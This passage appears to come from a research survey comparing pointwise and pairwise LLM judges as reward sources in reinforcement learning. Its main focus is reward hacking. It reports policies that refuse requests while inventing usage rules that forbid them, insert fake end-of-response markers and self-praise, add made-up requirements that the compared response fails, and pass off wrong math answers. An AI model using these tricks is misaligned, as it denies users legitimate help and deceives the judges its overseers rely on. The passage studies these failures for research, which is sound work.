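The strong model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It replaced the human labelers used in ordinary RLHF. For the pointwise judges, it scored responses from a public preference dataset, and the team fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores. The team then trained policies against the small judges using GRPO with groups of eight responses. To check for reward hacking, they had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

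Some of the small judges gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning before a round of reinforcement learning. Every judge's prompt included an instruction to mark down responses written to manipulate the verdict, because policies had produced such responses in early runs.

### Training against pointwise scores

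The pointwise judges scored each response from 0 to 9. Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason in writing eventually received a 9 from their own judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then dropped. Using larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point didn't prevent it.

When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The team read 100 responses from one of these policies and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused the request, made up a usage rule that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. These responses got high grades from gpt-oss-120b, even after the team rewrote its prompt to target the trick.

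The judges' test results gave little warning of any of this. The table shows how well several pointwise judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Pointwise judge | Agreement | Policies' final grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
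| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning produced policies with high grades. The team concludes that access to this reasoning makes a judge more effective, meaning that the resulting policies earn high grades from gpt-oss-120b. The policy the team inspected earned them by manipulation. Imitating the reasoning may also give the small judge gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so that a trick that fools the small judge fools the large one too.

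### Training against pairwise verdicts

For the pairwise runs, the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to pick the better of two responses, with no ties allowed. The judge matched gpt-oss-120b's choice 90.0% of the time without written reasoning and 94.8% with it. The policy was Llama 3.1 8B, and its reward was the group win rate. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware, so the team ran no larger pairwise experiments.

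The outcome followed the same pattern. The policy trained without written reasoning exploited its judge in a way that gpt-oss-120b's verdicts exposed. The policy trained with reasoning did very well according to gpt-oss-120b, again by manipulation. **Policies hacked both formats, and in both, the better judge produced tricks that also fooled the model meant to catch them.**

The tricks also worked on Arena-Hard 2, again with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator. The benchmark can adjust its scores for style, such as length and formatting. The table gives the adjusted score first, then the raw one:

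| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise reasoning judge (4B) | 89.6% / 85.6% | 39.1% / 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise reasoning judge (8B) | 90.8% / 99.2% | 86.2% / 97.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% / 89.3% | 86.8% / 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% / 31.8% | 8.2% / 8.7% |

The high scores reflect how well the tricks worked, not how good the responses were. Nemotron, a model from the same family and almost nine times as large, won only 8.2% of the time on hard prompts. The two trained policies' adjusted scores differed by 1.2 points in creative writing, which is within the margin of error. On hard prompts, the pairwise policy led by 47 points, far more than chance could explain.

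The comparison doesn't show that pairwise training produces more powerful exploits, because the two policies' judges also differed in size. The team also trained a policy with an 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge, but the results don't include its Arena-Hard score. Arena-Hard's pairwise format may also favor tricks learned in side-by-side comparisons. With only one policy per format, some of the gap could come from which trick each training run happened to find.

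The form of the reward may also have contributed. A pointwise score can't exceed 9, so once all eight responses to a prompt score 9, a better trick doesn't increase the policy's reward. But a pairwise judge that must pick a winner still favors the more persuasive of two manipulative responses.

### Attacks on the comparator

The pointwise and pairwise policies shared some tricks. Both inserted fake markers to make the judge treat the response as finished, then added praise for their own work. These tricks can raise the judge's rating of a response whether or not the judge also sees another response.

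The pairwise policy also restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements, which put the other response at a disadvantage because it didn't meet them. A policy can therefore gain from a pairwise judge by making the other response look worse, which context independence rules out for a pointwise judge.

Suppose eight responses are equally good, but one contains text that lowers the judge's score for any response shown beside it by two points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that response has a win rate of 0.88 within the group, and the other seven have win rates of 0.45. GRPO then gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. A pointwise judge would score all eight the same, so the response would gain no advantage, provided the text doesn't affect how the judge values the response that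 contains it.

However, a response that fools a pointwise judge into scoring it two points higher also gets an advantage of 2.65. GRPO rewards the two kinds of trick equally, and pointwise scoring prevents only one of them.

The three-response test would not detect this attack. Taking two points off every comparator has the same effect on the log-odds as adding two points to r(a), so the remainder c stays at zero. If the judge scores both responses, researchers could detect the attack by deleting the manipulative text and checking whether the other response's score goes up. If the judge only names a winner, they could rescore the policy's responses one at a time, since a trick that depends entirely on the comparator would then stop working.

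The policy has no access to the response it will be compared with, so it can't point out specific mistakes in it. It can only make general attacks, such as changing what the task seems to require. The pointwise policy's trick may have had this effect on Arena-Hard too, even though the policy learned it without a comparator. If GPT-4.1 treated the task as forbidden by a rule, it would penalize any response that had done the task.

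### Hacking without a comparator

Math problems make it easier to see what a pointwise judge misses, because each answer is either right or wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school problems. The judge read the problem and one solution, with no correct answer to check against, and the reward came from its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". These are the results for a policy with half a billion parameters after 150 steps:

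| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| None (reward for correct answers) | – | 33% → 32% |

The last row is a control in which the reward was based on the correct answers. This policy didn't improve even then, so its failure to improve with the 7-billion-parameter judge isn't evidence of hacking. But the large drops in accuracy came from training against the weaker judges. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about five points when the reward was based on the correct answers, but showed no detectable gain with any of the judges.

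Policies could fool a judge with errors simpler than a made-up rule. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones before training tended to be fooled less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69.

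*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a similar pattern when Qwen3 models trained on verdicts about single answers. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while only 20% were correct. Requiring approval from judges in three model families still let through 55% of these wrong answers.

### Does context independence protect against hacking?

The argument that it does goes roughly like this:

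1. A policy can only exploit errors that the judge makes.
2. A pairwise judge makes some errors that depend on the comparator, and a pointwise judge can't make these.
3. A pointwise judge therefore has fewer errors to exploit.
4. A policy trained against a judge with fewer errors will hack less.

The first premise follows from the definition of reward hacking. The second is also true, but a policy can't exploit every such error. For example, it can't choose whether its response comes first or second, so if the order is random, a position effect adds only noise that the policy can't learn to exploit. Contrast effects are a greater risk, because the policy controls its own tone and style, and irrelevant changes of tone flipped pairwise verdicts far more often than pointwise ones.

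| Exploit | Does it need a comparator? |
|---|---|
| A fluent solution with a wrong answer | No |
| Praise for the response within the response | No |
| Fake markers that the response has ended | No |
| A made-up rule that justifies a refusal | No |
| An assertive or wordy style | No, but it may work better beside a plainer response |
| Made-up requirements that the other response fails | Yes, for the part of the gain that comes from lowering the other response |

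Most of these exploits work on a judge that reads one response at a time. Even made-up requirements could raise a pointwise score if the judge credited the response for meeting them.

The third step doesn't follow from the second, because seeing another response can also prevent errors. A judge that reads a refusal beside a helpful answer has some evidence that the request was reasonable. If both responses contain the same trick, its effects may cancel out. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024), an early study of fixed phrases added to a text, found pointwise scoring much easier to manipulate than comparison.

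A judge's weakness to a phrase matters in training only if the policy writes that phrase. After about 300 rewarded samples, a policy in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) exploited a weakness planted in a judge, but a policy that hardly ever produced the required pattern did not. Wang's runs sampled 64 responses per step, or 9,600 in 150 steps. A phrase that the policy writes once in a million responses would have about a 1% chance of appearing in that many samples. Policies often use an assertive tone or give confident wrong answers, so training can reinforce these habits from the start.

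This also weakens the fourth premise. A policy needs only one error that it can find and repeat, so removing a whole class of errors may make little difference if an easily exploited one remains. Wang's results suggest that a more accurate judge limits the damage, but the judges that accepted every solution were just as context independent as the better ones.

### Direct comparisons of the two formats

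One experiment on problems with known answers does favor pointwise judging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model roughly comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In a side experiment, the policy hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. The team attributes this to the judge preferring solutions for reasons other than correctness.

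Policies are likely to exploit a pairwise judge that must always pick a winner. Suppose 70% of a policy's solutions are correct and the judge compares two independent ones. Both are correct 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so correctness can't decide the winner in 58% of pairs. In those pairs, the judge rewards something else, such as length or layout. An accurate pointwise judge would give two correct solutions the same score, regardless of layout.

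In this experiment too, the policy learned to hack a judge that assessed one solution at a time. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own, and these appeared in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

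Other results favor pairwise comparison. When *Pref-GRPO* trained an image generator on pointwise scores from HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but image quality began to collapse around step 160, with heavily oversaturated colors. Training on pairwise win rates avoided this. The paper attributes the collapse to the way GRPO magnifies tiny score gaps. But converting pointwise scores into win rates also helped, without a pairwise judge.

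Jia and colleagues describe a similar contrast in creative writing. Policies trained on scalar rewards often append long explanations of how well the response meets the request, even when it doesn't. Their policy trained with a pairwise generative judge padded its writing far less. But the two policies also differed in training algorithm, and the pairwise judge wrote critiques, so pairwise comparison alone may not explain the difference. ByteDance's claim that Pairwise-RL reduced hacking has the same kind of problem.

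Kenton and colleagues' main experiment complicates the case against letting one text influence how a judge sees another. They added a critic, which read each solution and argued to the judge that it was wrong. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, so it rose whenever the judge lowered the solution's score. Without a word limit, the critic soon won on almost every prompt by writing at length. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution.

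With the standard judge and critiques limited to 50–150 words, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without a critic, and stayed near that level for much longer. With training on the correct answers, accuracy reached 77.3%. Unlike a response scored by its win rate within a group, the critic had read the solution it was attacking, so it could win by pointing out a real mistake.

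## Which design recent systems chose, and why

Policies can exploit both kinds of judge, so developers also weigh cost, accuracy and consistency when choosing between them. Several makers of large language models compare responses in pairs to train on open-ended tasks. Other teams train on pointwise scores, and one of them did so even though it had a slightly more accurate pairwise model.

### Pointwise training with a pairwise check

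Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the model behind these characters over 15 versions. The team trained a scalar reward model and a pairwise classifier from the same Llama 3.1 70B weights, but only the scalar model's scores guide reinforcement learning. To evaluate a new version, they use both models to estimate how often its responses beat the previous version's, which they say helps limit reward hacking.

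In one experiment, three annotators labeled each pair of responses. The team trained both designs on different selections of these labels, then tested them on pairs with one randomly chosen label and on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Each cell gives pointwise accuracy, then pairwise:

| Training labels | Random test labels | Unanimous test labels |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.0% / 59.1% | 66.8% / 67.1% |
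| Unanimous only | 59.0% / 60.6% | 70.9% / 72.9% |
| All three per pair | 58.9% / 61.5% | 70.6% / 72.1% |
| One at random per pair | 60.2% / 60.7% | 71.0% / 72.5% |

After training, the pairwise model led in every comparison, but by less than three points. These figures don't show how often the two models disagreed. With accuracies of 71.0% and 72.5%, they could have disagreed on anywhere from 1.5% to 57% of pairs. If the rate was close to 1.5%, using one model to check the other would add little. Both models also learned from the same kind of labels, so they could share any bias the annotators had.

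Nie and colleagues don't explain why they used pointwise scores for training, but other parts of their system also need a score for each response. For example, they sample several responses to a prompt and keep the best one for later training only if its score passes a threshold. A pairwise model can't provide such a score without another response to compare against. But the pointwise scores weren't comparable between prompts. Long conversations scored systematically lower, so picking prompts with low average scores produced four times too many role-play and romantic chats. A fixed threshold presumably has the same problem.

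The team found its clearest case of overfitting by comparing two sources of conversations rather than two reward model designs. The reward model's estimated win rate for version 12 was 70.7% on user conversations but 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, the share of users who engaged hardly changed, and the amount of engagement among those users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

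The live tests also suggest that preferences from side-by-side comparisons apply, to some extent, to people who see one response. Annotators compared responses, while each user in a live test talked to only one version, and seven of the eight versions tested after launch increased engagement. However, engagement isn't the same as quality, and some versions also added features such as image generation.

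Meta also tried predicting users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. These reactions avoid side-by-side comparison but have other biases. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and rarely gave one to a clarifying question. The team decided not to use these signals directly in reinforcement learning.

### A pairwise model that ignores order

The *ReinDriveGen* team chose pairwise rewards to train a generator of driving videos. The videos show rare events, such as a car spinning or rolling over, and the vehicles often come out distorted. The judge compares two pictures of the same vehicle. An image encoder first turns each picture into a list of numbers, z₁ or z₂. A small network h then reads both lists in each order, producing s₁₂ = h(z₁, z₂) and s₂₁ = h(z₂, z₁). The judge's verdict is

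P(picture 1 beats picture 2) = σ((s₁₂ − s₂₁) / 2)

Suppose s₁₂ is 1.4 and s₂₁ is −0.2. The first picture then wins with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. Swapping the pictures swaps the two outputs, which gives σ(−0.8), or 31%. The two probabilities add up to one whatever the network's weights, so this formula rules out the position effect that ByteDance's penalty for inconsistent verdicts only discourages. The design is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the inputs reverses the sign of the log-odds.

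The judge can still use the comparison. If h were just a weighted sum, u·z₁ + v·z₂, the log-odds would be

(s₁₂ − s₂₁) / 2 = ½(u − v)·z₁ − ½(u − v)·z₂

This is a difference between two separate scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Any benefit from joint input must therefore come from the nonlinear layers in h, which can combine features of the two pictures. Those layers also allow contrast effects and cycles, so an antisymmetric judge isn't necessarily context independent.

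The design also reduces the computation needed for comparisons. The large encoder runs once per picture and the small network runs twice per pair, so comparing 16 pictures in all 120 pairs takes 16 runs of the encoder and 240 of the small network. A language model that reads two responses in one input would have to process each pair in full twice to get the same guarantee.

The training pairs help explain why the pairwise model reached 95% accuracy, compared with 91% for the pointwise one. To create worse pictures, the team gave the video generator guidance for only every second or fourth frame. Both pictures in a pair show the same vehicle at the same moment, so the judge can ignore distance and paint color and look for generation errors. A pointwise model has to distinguish blur caused by distance from blur caused by the generator.

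The shared encoder rules out many other explanations for the gap, but the two models' outputs also differed. The pointwise scores ranged only from 0 to 1, so the pointwise model could give the better picture at most a 73% chance of winning, which is σ(1). This limit may have made the model harder to train, though it doesn't prevent a correct ranking.

In training, a video's reward was the share of the other 15 videos that it beat with more than 85% confidence, averaged over the vehicles and frames. The team compared this with pointwise rewards on five scenarios, training for 200 steps with each. In the example images, pairwise training produced cars with more realistic shapes, textures and lighting. Pointwise training helped less and sometimes introduced artifacts. The comparison includes no scores, so the size of the difference is unclear.

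The team blames reward hacking, arguing that training on pointwise scores magnifies negligible differences. But the pairwise run also replaced raw scores with win rates, a change that had helped in *Pref-GRPO* even with a pointwise judge. This experiment couldn't have tested win rates with its pointwise model as a control without changing the 85% threshold, because that model's probabilities never exceed 73%.

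In the main training run, the team measured progress with the same pairwise model that supplied the reward. The scores rose steadily, but they would also have risen if the generator had learned to exploit that model's errors.

### Order reversals and pointwise image rewards

Bai and colleagues made the opposite choice for a judge of generated and edited images. To explain why, they showed three general-purpose models pairs of edited images in both orders:

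| Model | Correct, one order | Correct, other order | Verdicts that changed | Correct when the verdict held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% | 59.9% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 51.5% | 54.7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |

The last column can be calculated from the others, because a verdict that changes with the order is right in exactly one order. Qwen3.5-9B was about equally accurate in both orders but changed its verdict more than half the time. Among verdicts that stayed the same in both orders, the 8-billion-parameter model was right as often as the 72-billion-parameter one, so order effects account for most of the difference in their overall accuracy.

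Bai and colleagues also chose pointwise scoring because it takes less compute. They trained most of their image models with 16 or 24 images per prompt. Scoring a group of 24 takes 24 pointwise evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 276, or 552 if each pair is judged in both orders. Each evaluation is long because the judge writes its own list of criteria before scoring. Comparing each image with only a few others would take less compute, but they object that the reward would then depend on which others were chosen.

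The order reversals are the weaker argument, because none of the three models was trained specifically as a judge, and J1's consistency reward and *ReinDriveGen*'s formula show that developers can reduce or remove position effects. The compute argument still holds for a judge that writes a long assessment each time.

The pointwise judge wasn't clearly more accurate on those edited images. It scored 58.2%, while the untrained pairwise judges Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 62.0% and 65.8%. But the pointwise figure probably counts ties as errors, because the same judge scored only 30.9% before training, far below guessing. If the pairwise judges had to be right in both orders, their scores would fall to about 40% and 53%.

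Training greatly reduced ties, from 56.6% to 20.7% of pairs on one set of generated images. This was partly because the team trained the judge on pairs, using nearly the same rule as IRPM. When they rewarded the probability of winning instead, the scores moved toward the extremes, as they did with IRPM.

The scores also stayed useful as the policy improved. After 300 steps of training an image editor, the spread of rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9%, compared with 50.5% for EditScore, another pointwise judge that is eight times as large. This weakens the objection that pointwise scores inevitably bunch together. The extra spread made little difference to the final editors, which scored 4.52 and 4.51 on ImgEdit, up from 4.30. None of the experiments trained a policy on pairwise rewards.

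### Pairwise rewards in large language models

ByteDance, Moonshot AI and NVIDIA each report using automatic checks for tasks such as math and code, and pairwise judges for tasks without a checkable answer. According to ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking*, comparing responses directly makes training more stable and keeps the judge from focusing too much on irrelevant details. Tripathi and colleagues found that untrained judges focused more on such details when they compared responses directly. ByteDance trained its judge on human preferences, which may have helped, but the report includes no test of its claim about irrelevant details. It also doesn't specify what each response was compared with or the order in which the judge saw the responses.

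Moonshot's Kimi K2 serves as its own judge. Moonshot describes this as a way to get scalable feedback on tasks such as writing research reports. According to *Kimi K2*, a reader's summary of the technical report, the model ranks its own responses by comparing pairs against several sets of written criteria, some of them from human annotators. Each response is therefore compared with others from the same policy, but the criteria don't depend on those responses. A judge given criteria can still be influenced by other things, as Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test showed.

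*Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) gives the most detail. Its judge is a 235-billion-parameter model that reads two responses, reasons about both, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). In training, the judge lost reward in proportion to how far its scores and ranking were from the human labels. NVIDIA included every pair in both orders to prevent a position effect.

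The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing all 120 pairs would have required too many judge calls, so the team arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one with the next, which takes 16 calls. Each response appears in two comparisons, once in the first position and once in the second, and its reward is the average of its two scores.

The circle cancels a uniform position effect without extra calls. If the judge adds 0.3 points to whichever response comes first, every response's average rises by 0.15, and GRPO subtracts that as part of the group mean. But the judge reads each pair in only one order, so a position effect that varies between pairs would remain.

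A response's reward can also depend on the responses shown beside it. Suppose the judge scores a response half a point lower when those beside it are better and half a point higher when they are worse. A response worth 3 would then get 2.5 or 3.5. If the responses are arranged randomly, this adds noise but doesn't consistently favor any of them.

When the two scores are equal, the team uses the ranking to separate them:

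first score = tied score + (3.5 − ranking)

second score = tied score + (ranking − 3.5)

If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 3, the scores become 4.5 and 3.5. If the ranking is 2, they become 5.5 and 2.5. A tied pair can therefore end up further apart than a pair scored 4 and 3, whose scores don't change.

The judge scores each response separately, so the team could also adjust for length, an adjustment Dong and colleagues had found easier with a scalar model. Responses had been getting longer during training, mostly in the policy's private reasoning, which is not part of the judge's input. Rewarding shorter responses within each group cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

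*Nemotron 3 Nano* uses a generative judge because earlier work had found that such judges generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and reduce the risk of reward hacking. These findings support having the judge write out its reasoning, but not necessarily having it compare several responses in the same context.

A later NVIDIA project, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), used the same kind of judge but compared all pairs to improve the training signal. In a group of 16, each reward would average 15 scores instead of two, which reduces random error and the influence of any one neighbor.

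### What decided the choices

Group size alone doesn't explain these decisions, because teams with similar groups chose differently:

| System | Responses per prompt | Reward | What one judgment involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReinDriveGen* | 16 | All pairs | A small network reads stored image features |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 16 | Pairs around a circle | A 235-billion-parameter model reasons about two responses |
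| Bai and colleagues | 16 or 24 | Pointwise | A 9-billion-parameter model writes and applies criteria |

The compute needed for each judgment explains more of the choice. Comparing all pairs took little compute with a small network that reuses stored features, but it takes a lot with a judge that writes an assessment each time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* shows that a developer may still be willing to use that much compute.

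Concern about order also led teams to different designs. One used an antisymmetric formula, another alternated positions around a circle, and a third chose pointwise scoring.

A task's subjectivity determines whether developers need a preference judge, but not whether that judge is pointwise or pairwise. Meta used pointwise scores to train its characters for engaging conversation, which is a very subjective goal. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses both formats for tasks without a single right answer. A pairwise judge compares general responses with a fixed reference, and a pointwise judge marks each criterion for a research report as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

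*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, varies its judging method by criterion. Its judges score one report at a time on whether it meets the request, but compare two reports on reasoning and synthesis. For evidence they do both, with 106 checks on single reports and 38 comparisons. A training reward could similarly use pointwise checks for explicit requirements and pairwise comparisons for qualities that are hard to score in isolation.
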